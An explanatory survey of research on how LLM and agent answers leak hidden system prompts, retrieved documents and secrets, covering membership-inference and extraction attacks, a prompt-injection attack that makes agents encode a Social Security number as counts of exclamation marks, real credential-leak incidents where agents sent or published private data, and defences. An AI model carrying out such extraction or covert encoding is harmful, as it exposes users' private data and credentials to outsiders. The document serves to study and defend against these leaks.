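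Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, used this test to detect whether someone had secretly changed an assistant's system prompt to promote a religion or an ideology. In one experiment, the altered prompts told the model to believe in a conspiracy theory and let this belief guide its answers without mentioning it. The questions were about general politics and didn't refer to the theory. The test detected all 62 altered prompts on GPT-4o and 61 of 62 on Claude Sonnet 4. Across all their experiments, it raised a false alarm in 5 of 196 comparisons where the prompt hadn't changed.

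They also ran the test on xAI's long, published system prompt for Grok 4 and a version they had edited to favour conservative Christian views. The test was right in all 50 comparisons, but these all used the same edited prompt, so the result shows only that the test works reliably on one change to a long prompt. It may not detect other changes.

A positive result shows only that something differs, and a model update could also cause it. The test doesn't reveal what the other prompt contains, and a negative result doesn't prove that the prompts are identical. The test can also be too sensitive for its purpose. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can shift the answers detectably, so a rival who copied a prompt and reworded it slightly might appear to be using a different one.

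This sensitivity suggests that answers contain far more information about a system prompt than inverters recover. Someone who already has the full text can detect a change of a few letters, while an inverter working only from the answers can miss a whole rule. An attacker with a short list of possible prompts, perhaps from an old leak or a published template, could therefore learn much more than one who has to reconstruct the prompt from the answers alone.

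## What do answers reveal about retrieved documents and examples in the prompt?

Answers can reveal whether a particular document is in an assistant's collection, and someone who asks enough questions can gather much of what the documents say. There is far less evidence that answers reveal details of a document without stating them.

A retrieved document is supposed to supply the content of the answer, so some disclosure is intended. Privacy depends on how much the answer reveals beyond what the task requires. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that answers a question about the common side effects of radiation therapy and adds details that identify a patient.

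### How documents and examples reach the prompt

In retrieval-augmented generation, software converts the user's question and every document into embeddings, then gives the model the few documents most similar to the question (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026, *Retrieved But Not Reliable*).

A prompt can also contain *in-context examples*, which are solved cases for the model to imitate. Each might consist of a passage, a question about it and the correct answer. A service may store thousands of these and retrieve the ones most similar to each request, because relevant examples produce better answers.

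Retrieval also helps an attacker, who can bring a particular record into the prompt by sending similar text. If the service chose its examples at random, that record would almost never be there.

### Testing for a record with unfinished text

*Membership inference* means deciding whether a particular record was in the context or the collection. Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, warn that finding someone's clinical notes in a tool built for one disease could disclose that person's condition. Their attacker already has the text, a question about it and the correct answer, so may learn little more if that text is the clinical notes. The attacker learns more when the text is harmless but the collection is sensitive, as with a routine appointment letter in a store of records about one illness.

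The simpler of their two attacks uses only the service's final answers:

1. The attacker sends the first word of the text with the question, then the first two words with the same question, and so on.
2. The attacker measures how similar each answer is to the correct one, using embeddings.
3. The attacker divides each similarity by the number of words sent and adds up the results.

In symbols, where aᵢ is the answer to the first i words and a is the correct answer:

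score = Σ similarity(aᵢ, a) / i

Suppose a model receives the text "Mrs Hale came in on Monday with a rash caused by penicillin" one word at a time, and is asked after each word what caused the rash. Each correct answer adds 1 divided by the number of words received so far to the score, and any other answer adds 0. If the record is in the collection, "Mrs Hale" may be enough to retrieve it, and the model can copy "penicillin" from it. The score is then 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/12, or about 2.10. If the record is absent, the model can't answer until it receives the twelfth word, and the score is 1/12, or about 0.08. Dividing by the number of words gives most weight to early correct answers, which are the hardest to explain without the record.

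The other attack estimates how probable the service's model finds the text. The service doesn't reveal probabilities, so the attacker uses a small model of their own, called a *reference model*:

1. The attacker sends unfinished pieces of the text without the question and asks the service for one more token each time. The last request contains the full text and the question.
2. The attacker measures how similar each predicted word is to the word that actually comes next.
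3. The attacker runs the same pieces through the reference model, with a similar retrieval system, and records both the similarity and the log-probability of the true word.
4. From these pairs, the attacker learns to estimate a log-probability from a similarity. Applying this to the service's predictions and averaging the results gives the score.

This requires a service that accepts unfinished prompts and lets users limit a reply to one token. A service that takes the passage and question separately and combines them itself would block most of it.

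### What survives rewording

An attacker may have only a different version of the text, so Kulkarni and colleagues had a Llama model paraphrase every passage. They tested both attacks on three collections drawn from sources including encyclopedia articles, news and online reviews. The table gives the range across the collections when the attacker used every possible prefix. The *AUC* is the probability that a record in the collection scores higher than one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. "Found" is the share of the collection's records that the attacker detects while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of absent ones.

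| Service's model | Final answers only: AUC | Found | Reference model: AUC | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.68–0.86 | 7–36% | 0.85–0.88 | 18–32% |
| Gemma 2B | 0.79–0.89 | 12–27% | 0.88–0.89 | 9–17% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.54–0.57 | 2–4% | 0.88–0.90 | 20–64% |

Paraphrasing offers limited protection because the retrieval software searches by meaning, so a reworded passage still brings up the original. Both attacks generally worked better with the exact text. Older attacks usually outperformed both in that case, but they need token probabilities or unusually long requests and replies.

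The final-answer attack nearly failed on Gemma 7B, the largest model tested, and Kulkarni and colleagues don't explain why. All three models are small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about commercial assistants. The prompts contained only one example, and the models always chose the most likely token, whereas random sampling would add noise. The researchers also trained their final classifier on records they knew to be present or absent, and a real attacker would have to obtain similar labelled records. Using every prefix of a 400-word passage takes about 400 requests, although the reference-model attack did almost as well with the first tenth of them.

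### Testing for a document with ordinary questions

An attacker needs far fewer requests to test whether a collection contains a particular document. In *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) had a language model write roughly thirty questions per document, each specific enough that a system should need the document to answer it. Each question begins with a short description of the subject, which helps the system find the right document, and asks for "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The attacker then checks the replies against the document. Two detectors flagged at most 5 per cent of these questions as suspicious, while one of them flagged more than 90 per cent of the requests in most earlier attacks.

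*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of queries to five by asking open questions, which get more detailed answers. Software splits each answer into sentences, and a small model judges whether the document supports each one. An answer scores 1 if the document supports at least one of its sentences, and -1 if it is a reply such as "I don't know". The attacker then averages the five scores.

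The researchers tested the attack with four models, using 1,000 stored and 1,000 absent documents from each of three collections. The AUC ranged from 0.757 to 0.991. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the attack found between 31 and 91 per cent of the stored documents. Even at 91 per cent, about half of the positive results will be wrong if only one in a hundred tested documents is stored. The attack beat the thirty-question method in nearly every comparison, but the researchers had limited that method to five questions, the same number the attack used.

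The five questions are also not entirely ordinary. The example that Nguyen and colleagues print opens by telling the system to reply only "I don't know" if the context lacks the answer. Few customers would write this instruction, which makes a missing document much easier to recognise. *E-MIA* (2026) takes a similar approach with exam-style questions in four formats.

All these attacks rely on the system giving better answers when it has the document. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes this as turning a measure of the system's usefulness into a privacy leak. The signal is weaker when the system can answer well without the document. Naseh and colleagues found that models could often answer questions about a document they hadn't been given, and another document in the collection may contain the same facts. Both are more likely with published research, which these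 tests used, than with a private letter.

### Subtracting what the model already knew

An auditor measuring a leak also has to determine whether the model got the information from its context or from training. Flemings, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models*, give the example of a user who asks for John Doe's address when a retrieved passage contains it. If the model still gives the address after the passage is removed, it must have learned it in training. An auditor who only compared the answer with the passage would wrongly conclude that the address leaked from the passage.

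They propose a measure called *context influence*, which compares the probability of each token in the answer with and without the sensitive text:

influence = | log P(token | full context) − log P(token | context without the sensitive text) |

The total for an answer is the sum over its tokens. Suppose a model answers "14 Elm Street" for two people, and each person's address is in a retrieved passage. The first person is private, while the second is famous and has a widely published address. The probabilities are invented and leave out "Street", which is almost certain after "Elm".

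| Person and token | With the passage | Without it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private person, "14" | 0.60 | 0.006 | 4.61 |
| Private person, "Elm" | 0.90 | 0.03 | 3.40 |
| Famous person, "14" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Famous person, "Elm" | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The passage makes the private person's address 3,000 times as likely to appear, but the famous person's address only 1.2 times as likely, so the totals are about 8.0 and 0.2. Comparing the texts directly would count the two addresses as equal leaks.

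An attacker with the model's weights could use the same ratios to judge whether the passage was in the context. But context influence can overstate that attacker's evidence, because it ignores whether the passage made each token more or less likely. If the passage doubles the probability of one token and halves that of the next, the two changes cancel out for the attacker, while context influence adds them together.

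Context influence comes from *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that one record changes the probability of any output by at most a set factor. Differential privacy limits this factor for every possible context and answer, whereas context influence measures it for one answer that a model gave.

To test the measure, the researchers compared two 1.3-billion-parameter models, GPT-Neo and OPT. GPT-Neo's training data included abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, and OPT's did not. Both models answered 1,000 medical questions with the relevant abstracts in the prompt. Average context influence was 38.8 for GPT-Neo and 45.7 for OPT, as expected if GPT-Neo relied less on the prompt. Yet GPT-Neo copied at least half its answer directly from the abstract in 54 cases, compared with 47 for OPT. That difference could be chance, but when the researchers amplified the effect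 of the context, the counts rose to 206 and 151. OPT still had the higher influence. Because the two models also differ in other ways, this is only modest evidence that the measure can distinguish what a model takes from the prompt from what it learned in training.

Flemings and colleagues warn that a low score can give a false sense of security. If a model memorised a private address in training, the retrieved passage adds little, so the score is low, but anyone who asks may still get the address.

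A high score also doesn't prove that anything went wrong, since a summary should depend heavily on the article it summarises. To find what an answer reveals beyond its task, an auditor can remove only the part of the context that the task doesn't need, such as the patient's details in the radiation example. If the answer about side effects becomes more or less probable without those details, they affected the answer even if it never mentions them. Flemings and colleagues measured the influence of short pieces of text this way, but didn't single out private details. Pieces near the start of the context generally had the most effect, and the first ten or so tokens of an answer depended most on the context.

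Measuring context influence requires the model's probabilities, but an attacker can make a rougher comparison using text alone. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* describes an attack that compares a retrieval system's answers with those of an ordinary model. A trained classifier picks out the parts that contain private information, with a reported accuracy above 90 per cent for collections on a single subject. The attack uses specially built queries, so it isn't passive.

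### Copying a collection by asking about it

An attacker who wants the content of a collection doesn't need a copy of any document. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Leaks*, start from the collection's general subject, such as medicine:

1. A language model lists varied terms related to the subject.
2. The attacker turns one into a natural question, such as how genetic disorders appear and how doctors diagnose them, and saves the answer.
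3. If the answer is useful, the attacker picks a new term that is still close to the answer but as far as possible from the question just asked.
4. When the answers start to repeat or the assistant can't help, the attacker returns to the list and tends to avoid terms like those that failed.

An attacker who doesn't know the subject can often work it out by comparing the assistant's answers with an ordinary model's.

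In the main test, the attacker asked 256 questions. On a medical collection with Llama 3.1 8B, 92 per cent of them got a useful answer. The attack's "extraction efficiency" was 87 per cent, meaning that most of the documents retrieved were new, not repeats. This figure does not measure the share of the collection that the attacker obtained. The system passed the model four documents per question, so 256 questions could draw on at most 1,024 documents, less than 1 per cent of the roughly 112,000 in the data set.

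An answer can draw on a retrieved document without revealing its exact wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers' word-for-word overlap with the documents was only 0.28, while their similarity in meaning was 0.71. The attacker mostly gets paraphrases, which may be enough to copy a reference work but can easily omit an exact figure or an account number.

The researchers also built a substitute collection from the answers to 512 questions about Pokémon, which the model knew little about by itself. When the original system filtered incoming requests, a model using the substitute answered 43 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly. Collections built by two cruder attacks scored zero because the filters had blocked their requests. The original collection scored 94 per cent without defences, so the substitute was useful but much worse, although the paper describes its performance as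 close to the original's.

### What an independent test found

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, tested this attack on four collections, alongside five others that all add a command to the query, such as "Please repeat all the context". With no defence in place, an average of 24.5 per cent of the documents that the natural questions retrieved were new, compared with 60.9 per cent for the best of the other attacks. The figure for natural questions rose to 35.5 per cent when the researchers required each question to differ from the earlier ones. The set-ups differ from those in *Silent Leaks*, but the 87 per cent reported there is clearly not typical.

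The benchmark also confirms that answers to natural questions reproduce little text word for word. On a Chinese medical collection, the overlap was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 60.7 for an attack that combined random tokens with a command to repeat the context.

The researchers tried four defences:

- A language model that rejects requests with an obvious intent to extract data stopped most of the attacks, but not the natural questions, which contain no such command.
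- A minimum similarity between question and document, set at 0.3, hardly affected the natural questions. Raising it to 0.5 or more stopped nearly every attack, but the system also missed more of the documents that honest users needed.
- An instruction not to reveal raw private information had less effect on the natural questions than on the other attacks.
- An instruction to summarise reduced copying in every attack. In the Chinese test, it cut the overlap for natural questions from 0.23 to 0.02.

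Qi and colleagues conclude that none of the four defenses gives complete protection. A summary can still contain the facts an attacker wants. An attacker may also ask the same natural question as a customer, and a filter that checks one question at a time can't tell the two apart.

### Content that the answers never state

The attacker in *Silent Leaks* collects content that the answers state openly. Each answer may be harmless and exactly what the service should provide, but the damage comes from collecting hundreds of them. Membership inference also uses stated content, but to infer that a particular document is in the collection, which the answers don't state.

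| Work | What it reveals | Copy of the text needed? | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Presence of an example | Yes, but a paraphrase will do | Text, plus a reference model for one attack |
| Naseh and colleagues | Presence of a document | Yes | Text |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Presence of a document | Yes | Text |
| Flemings and colleagues | Effect of a chosen passage on an answer | Yes | Token probabilities |
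| Wang and colleagues | Content, mostly in paraphrase | No | Text |

None of these studies shows an attacker recovering a detail, such as a patient's name, from answers that never mention or imply it. The closest evidence comes from Fairoze and colleagues, who trained a decoder to detect personal facts from emails, but their attacker also needed to know what to look for.

Context influence suggests that such traces could exist in answers based on documents, since removing part of the context changes the probability of what the model writes. But a large average influence might come entirely from content that the answer openly uses. An attacker looking for an unknown name would also have to compare many candidates, and the right document would have to be in the context each time, because a document that the software doesn't retrieve can't affect the answer.

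## Could a real password, key or identity number be recovered from an agent?

An outsider could plausibly recover a four-digit PIN from an agent's ordinary answers, but only if nearly everything favours the attacker. Nobody has shown that the same approach can recover a nine-digit identity number or a long random key. In the one experiment that extracted whole Social Security numbers from agents, the attackers told the agents to encode them. In the recorded thefts of real credentials, the thieves read secrets that a person or program had left exposed.

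### What an outsider needs

The passive attacks on hidden numbers depended on five conditions:

- The attacker knows which model the agent runs on. Decoders transfer only partly between models, so Fairoze and colleagues suggest that an attacker who is unsure could train one on several models at once. They did not test an attacker who can't query the model freely.
- The attacker knows the length and format of the secret. A decoder trained on four-digit numbers always outputs four digits, so it can't recover a six-digit code.
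- The agent's instructions mark the secret as protected. Fairoze and colleagues say their attack needs this, although Gemini 3.1 Pro still leaked a PIN from a memory file that had only a general note about confidentiality.
- The attacker can collect enough answers while the secret and the text around it stay the same.
- The task leaves the model free to vary its answers, as a request for random numbers does.

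An email assistant meets few of these conditions. A correspondent may not know which model writes the replies, and may receive only a few a week. New messages, appointments and memories also change the context between replies. The trace of a PIN in a cluttered memory file was already faint or absent on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. Emails leave plenty of room for variation, but decoders found no trace of numbers with two or more digits in open-ended prose.

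A support bot is a better target because every new conversation starts with the same system prompt. An attacker can ask for hundreds of answers in an afternoon, and several attackers can pool theirs. A developer who puts a staff discount code in the prompt will probably add an instruction to protect it. The main obstacle is that a bot told to discuss only the shop's products may refuse to write random numbers. An attacker could ask for made-up order numbers instead, though nobody has tested how much those would leak.

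A coding agent handles the most valuable secrets, because the files it reads often contain passwords and access keys. The format of these secrets is usually known, since many companies publish it. But the person who reads the agent's answers is usually the developer who owns the key. An outsider sees only what the agent publishes, such as code in a public project or a reply to a bug report. Each task also loads different files, so the key may be in the context for one answer but not the next.

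Test data and invented identifiers can vary a lot, unlike most code. In them, copying the secret outright may be a bigger danger than statistical leakage. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for software identifiers, more than half of its answers contained the PIN itself.

### How many answers a long secret needs

Suppose each answer reveals half a bit about the secret and never repeats what an earlier answer revealed. Identifying the secret with certainty would then take at least twice as many answers as the secret has bits of entropy. The last column shows how many times an attacker with the model's weights would have to run the model to score every possible value against all those answers.

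| Secret | Possible values | Entropy | Answers needed | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN | 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 27 | 270,000 |
| Nine-digit number | 1 billion | 29.9 bits | 60 | 60 billion |
| Random 128-bit key | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 bits | 256 | 8.7 × 10⁴⁰ |

Someone who gets three emails a week from an assistant would need nine weeks to collect 27 answers and more than a year and a half to collect 256. By then, the owner may have replaced the key.

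Accepting some risk of failure hardly reduces the number of answers an attacker needs. An attacker who tolerates a 5 per cent failure rate still needs at least 242 answers to recover the key, according to the formula Kaneko and Baldwin derive for secrets with many possible values.

Half a bit per answer is only an assumption, and the measured rates vary widely:

- Qwen3-8B's lists of ten numbers carried at least 0.27 bits each about a four-digit PIN.
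- The adaptive attack on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 82 per cent of four-digit secrets from four replies. By Fano's inequality, that takes at least 10.2 bits, or about 2.5 bits for each reply of a hundred numbers.
- *Spore* (2026), which describes an attack that probes models for private data, reports more than 1 bit per query on GPT-5.4. Its queries are designed to extract the data, so the figure says little about ordinary answers.

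Half a bit is therefore a low estimate for long lists of numbers from a leaky model, but it is probably far too high for everyday emails, where nobody has detected a secret multi-digit number leaking.

### Why a long key must come out in parts

For a key, scoring every possibility is a bigger problem than collecting the answers. With enough hardware to run the model a million times a second, an attacker could score every PIN against the collected answers in less than a second and every nine-digit number in about 17 hours, but scoring every 128-bit key would take about 3 × 10²⁷ years.

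The attacker would have to work out the key piece by piece. Programs often write a 128-bit key as 32 characters, each with 16 possible values. If the attacker could decode each character separately, they would have only 512 options to compare (32 × 16).

This works only if a partly correct key fits the answers better than a completely wrong one. If changing one character of the key changed the model's answers in an unrelated way, a key with 31 correct characters would fit no better than a random one, and the attacker couldn't tell that the guess was close.

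The digits of a number seem to leak at least partly independently of one another, because decoders found the first digit of many eight-digit secrets but missed most of the other digits. It is unclear whether this is also true of keys that mix letters and digits, a question Bhardwaj and colleagues leave to future work.

The attacker would also need to recover each character with very high accuracy. At 95 per cent, they would get all 32 characters right only 19 per cent of the time, if errors were independent. A partly wrong key could still be useful if the attacker knew which characters were doubtful. If there were four, 65,536 possible keys would remain, and a program could try them all on a service that didn't limit failed attempts.

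### What 41 per cent per digit means for a whole number

The longest secrets in the passive experiments had eight digits. The best decoder got 41 per cent of those digits right on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each digit were right or wrong independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole number would be

0.41⁸ ≈ 0.0008

or 0.08 per cent, about one success in 1,250 attempts. For a given average, this is also the highest rate that independent digits allow. The real accuracy is uneven, with the first digit much easier than the rest, and that makes the product smaller.

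But errors in different digits may not be independent. For four-digit secrets on Opus, the best accuracy per digit was 89 per cent. If errors were independent, at most 63 per cent of the secrets would be recovered in full, yet the adaptive attack recovered 82 per cent. In that attack, one wrong digit misdirects every later request, so the errors are concentrated in a few secrets and the rest are entirely correct.

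The same could happen with eight digits. An adaptive attack might always get the first digit, then get each later digit right 65 per cent of the time until its first mistake, and guess from there. It would also average 41 per cent per digit, but it would recover about 5 per cent of the numbers in full. The per-digit average therefore can't reliably predict how often an attack recovers a full number. A ninth digit at the same accuracy would lower the two estimates to about 0.03 and 3 per cent.

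### Real secrets have structure

Fairoze and colleagues drew their numbers at random. They point out that real ones have structure (some PINs are dates, for example), and that this could help or hinder an attacker.

Known structure in a secret helps an attacker by reducing the number of candidates. If a PIN is someone's birthday, written as a day and a month, it has 366 possible values instead of 10,000. At half a bit per answer, recovering those 8.5 bits would take 18 answers instead of 27. The last digit of a payment card number follows from the others by a public formula, so an attacker can discard nine out of ten candidates without collecting any more answers.

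Knowing a secret's structure sometimes gives the attacker only information that the answers would have revealed anyway. In Social Security numbers issued before 2011, the first three digits depend on the state. If knowing the state narrows those digits from a thousand possibilities to forty, the attacker needs about 4.6 fewer bits. But the leading digits are also the easiest to decode, so the two advantages overlap. The last four digits are harder to predict from public facts, and companies often ask for them to confirm someone's identity.

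A decoder trained on random numbers may also make mistakes on real ones. A model might treat 1207 as a date or 1234 as a familiar sequence, and its answers might then change in ways that were not in the decoder's training data. An attacker who suspects a birthday can fix this by training the decoder on dates. A number that the model almost never writes anyway poses a harder problem, because its absence from the answers reveals little.

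Passwords made of ordinary words might leak differently from numbers and keys. Holtzman and West found that a secret word such as "violin" can influence the plot of a story, so a password containing that word might do the same, whereas a random string has no meaning that could influence a plot. Nobody appears to have tested passwords made of words, and correctly guessing one word would still leave the rest of the password unknown.

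### Getting an agent to encode a Social Security number

Fairoze and colleagues recovered complete nine-digit numbers, but they used an active attack. The attack was a form of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker writes text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions.

The researchers built a test version of a personal assistant, modelled on products such as the open-source agent OpenClaw. Its context included several instruction files and a memory file about its user. A random Social Security number was near the top of the memory file, followed by invented journal entries, financial records, health notes and other personal material. The researchers tested ten numbers at each of seven context sizes, from no added memories to 256,000 tokens, for a total of 70 trials each on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

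As a control, they asked for the number directly, five times in each trial. Neither model revealed any part of it in about 350 requests. Claude often sent no reply.

The attack used two messages. As described earlier, the first asked for as many exclamation marks as the first digit. The second told the model to do the same for the other eight digits. To find wording that worked, the researchers had a small Qwen model write many versions and trained it by rewarding it for each reply with the right count.

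| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| First digit recovered | 68 of 70 | 62 of 70 |
| Whole number recovered | 52 of 70 (74%) | 29 of 70 (41%) |
| Whole number, contexts up to 16,000 tokens | 35 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Whole number, contexts of 64,000 tokens or more | 17 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Number also written openly | 69 of 70 | 0 of 70 |

The paper's rates for the last eight digits are higher, at 76.5 per cent on Opus and 46.8 per cent on Gemini, because they include only trials in which the first digit was correct. The table's figures for the whole number cover all 70 trials.

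The attack became less reliable on Opus as the context grew. It became more reliable on Gemini, but the difference is small enough to be chance. On both models, the attack still worked at least some of the time with 256,000 tokens, so a long memory file didn't reliably protect the number.

Claude wrote out the Social Security number in 69 of its 70 trials while working out how to encode it. An attacker would have learned more numbers by reading those replies than by counting the exclamation marks. Writing the number out also makes the attack easier to stop, because a filter that searches outgoing text for the user's number could catch it. That filter would have missed all 29 of Gemini's successful trials, because Gemini never wrote the number openly.

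### Why this isn't passive recovery of nine digits

In this experiment, the models sent the Social Security number because they followed instructions in the message. A count from zero to nine can encode one digit, so nine counts can encode all 29.9 bits of the number. The attacker designed the code, so they know how to read it. Without the instructions, there would be no reason for the number of exclamation marks in a reply to match a digit of the Social Security number.

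The 52 successes on Opus are therefore not evidence that its routine emails contain a recoverable nine-digit number. Fairoze and colleagues keep the two kinds of attack separate and base their claims about harmless requests only on the passive experiments.

The active attack is still a danger for an agent that answers strangers. It needs only two messages, while the passive attacks need many answers or long lists of numbers. It doesn't depend on subtle changes in probability, so making the model's random numbers more even would not prevent it. However, the attacker's message contains a strange instruction that a person or a program could notice, and the attack fails if the agent refuses to follow that instruction.

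### How secrets have actually escaped

An attacker may be able to get a secret without using a code, by asking for the whole document that contains it. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had their own email accounts, files and memory. The researchers planted a fictional man's Social Security number, bank account number and medical details in an agent's mailbox. The agent refused when someone other than its owner asked for the Social Security number in an email, but when the same person asked for the full email, the agent sent it with nothing removed.

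An outsider asked another agent for a list of emails in a particular file format, claiming the matter was urgent. The agent provided a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the outsider, and then the text of nine of them. These were laboratory demonstrations, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often.

An attacker has also recovered real credentials from agent records outside the laboratory. *An update on our recent security incident*, from the coding-tool maker Cursor, describes a theft that began when Fireworks, a company that ran AI models for Cursor, exposed an access key. The attacker used the key to copy stored records of coding-agent sessions, a few of which contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used those credentials to get into some of Cursor's other systems, found another credential there, and used it to put a malicious program in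 Cursor's extension marketplace, where up to 5,000 users may have downloaded it.

*Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a coding agent at Together AI, a company that hosts models, published a credential in one of the company's public code repositories. An intruder used the credential to download samples of customers' prompts, which included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

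Other secrets escaped through files that coding agents create, read or upload:

- The security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in settings files that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had saved on developers' machines and that later reached public repositories. It found another 1,160 in places such as shared settings and chat transcripts, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026).
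- xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, uploaded users' code together with its full history of changes. The Hacker News (2026) warned that the history could include passwords that a developer had saved and later deleted.
- A coding assistant exposed live passwords after repeatedly reading entire configuration files over ten sessions, as reported by Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*.

Secrets can also escape without appearing in any answer. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing decoy web addresses and credentials to popular AI services. Outsiders later visited some of the addresses and used some of the credentials, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Dragos found evidence of break-ins at AI providers, unauthorised access to customers' prompts and poor handling of data.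 In these cases, someone had access to the prompts and did not need to infer the secrets from the answers.

Models can also write out real keys that they memorised in training. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports extracting keys for commercial AI services from three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers found each key on public web pages, which suggests that the models had memorised them. The researchers did not check whether the keys still worked. None of the keys came from a hidden prompt, so this is different from leaking a secret in an agent's context.

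### Has anyone used statistical leakage in a real attack?

No public report appears to describe a theft in which someone inferred a secret from unrelated answers. In all the incidents above, the secret was written out somewhere an outsider could reach.

The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. The victim of a passive attack would see harmless requests and, perhaps weeks later, a stranger using the secret. An investigator would probably look for a stolen file or a careless employee first. Only the company that runs the model would see the attacker's practice queries, and a large set of requests for random numbers could easily pass for research or software testing. Even if the victim had planted a decoy credential, its use would show that someone had obtained it but not how they did so.

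Attackers have had little reason to infer secrets from ordinary answers. The detailed experiments on PINs date from 2026, and the attacks they describe require practice queries or the model's weights, as well as a good guess about the hidden prompt. A successful attack usually produces a ranked list of guesses, which the attacker has to test somewhere. By contrast, a credential found in a stored log or a public repository is complete and works until its owner replaces it.

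## Which defences reduce the leak?

Only keeping the secret out of the model's context removes statistical leakage completely. That works for passwords and keys, which a separate program can use on the model's behalf, but not for facts the model needs to answer. For those facts, methods based on differential privacy can set a mathematical limit on the leak, but they lower the quality of answers and take more computing power. Secrecy instructions, text filters, decoy words and random noise are easier to add to an existing assistant, but they don't guarantee any protection.

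### Instructions and text filters

An instruction to keep a secret leaves the secret in the context. Stricter wording made secret numbers easier to recover from Claude Opus 4.6 but harder to recover from Qwen3-8B, so developers can't count on it to help.

Instructions to keep a prompt secret often fail to prevent even direct disclosure. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, sent 1,200 commercial applications requests designed to extract their system prompts, and 1,064 revealed prompt content. About 52 per cent of those applications had prompts that forbade this.

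A text filter can catch a secret that the model writes out, but not one that it leaks through unrelated numbers. All the PINs that Bhardwaj and colleagues recovered in full came from lists that had passed a strict filter.

A language model that checks answers for private information can miss a leak too. In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) hid a unique string among the examples in a prompt and tried to tell from the output whether it was there. They tested two levels of secrecy instruction, then added GPT-5 as a judge to check the answers. The judge stopped an ordinary attack that told the model to ignore its instructions and reveal the private text, but it didn't stop the researchers' own attack, which detected the string almost every time on Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4.1.

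In one version of the attack, the attacker asks the model to give one label if a string is present in its context and another if it is absent. Either label looks harmless by itself, so a judge can approve every answer while the attacker learns the secret. Because this is an active attack, it doesn't measure what ordinary answers leak.

### Decoy words

Holtzman and West tried to draw the model's attention away from its secret word by telling it to focus on a second, decoy word and to mention neither. On Llama 4 Maverick, the guesser's accuracy for the real secret in the two-story test fell from 79 to 51 per cent, which is about chance. The guesser picked the right story for the decoy 71 per cent of the time.

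The decoy worked less well on other models. Accuracy for the real secret dropped by 16 to 19 points on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the decoy had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the guesser had to name a word, it named the real secret in 12 of 75 trials and the decoy in 9, but never both in the same trial.

In this experiment, each secret word always had the same decoy. An attacker who knew the pairs could identify the decoy from the story and look up the secret. A developer would therefore have to choose the decoy at random, without regard to the secret. Holtzman and West tested only single words. They think their result is probably close to the best decoys can do in practice.

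### Noise on the number tokens

Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to make the model's choice of numbers more random. Each time Qwen3-8B chose a token, they added random noise to the scores of the 22 tokens the model uses to write numbers. The attack recovered 4 of 6 PINs without noise, one when the noise had a standard deviation of 2, and none when it had a standard deviation of 4.

The test doesn't prove the noise was responsible. The researchers ran the model at 16-bit numerical precision without noise and at 8-bit precision with it, so the change in precision could have contributed. As a rough check, their main test used 8-bit precision without noise and recovered 24 of 50 PINs. At that rate, an attack would fail on all six PINs about 2 per cent of the time. Noise is therefore a plausible cause, but six PINs are too few to show how much it helps.

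The attacker in this test also scored the lists with the ordinary model, as if there were no noise. A better attacker could simulate the noise when scoring each candidate PIN. The noisy model's output distribution still depends on the PIN, so more lists would provide more evidence.

The researchers measured how much the noise harmed the model's predictions using *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. On a sample of Wikipedia text, the stronger noise raised perplexity from 8.30 to 10.27. Adding the same noise to every token raised it to 252, which would make the model useless. Even the smaller increase may understate a serious problem, because most words in an encyclopedia article aren't numbers. Noise that scrambles a random list could also scramble a price, a date or a sum, so a company would need to use it only when exact numbers don't matter.

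### Fewer and less varied answers

A model leaks almost nothing when it gives nearly the same answer whatever its secret, as Qwen did with the integers from 1 to 10. A company can limit the leak by having its assistant choose from a fixed set of approved replies. With four possible replies, one answer can reveal at most two bits about the secret.

Setting the temperature to zero can make the leak worse. Suppose that with the PIN 7312 in its context, a model's two most probable answers are 47, at 5.1 per cent, and 73, at 5.0 per cent. With the PIN 4408, the two probabilities are swapped. At temperature 1, a single answer reveals almost nothing about which PIN is in the context. At temperature zero, the model always writes 47 with the first PIN and 73 with the second, so one answer is enough to tell them apart.

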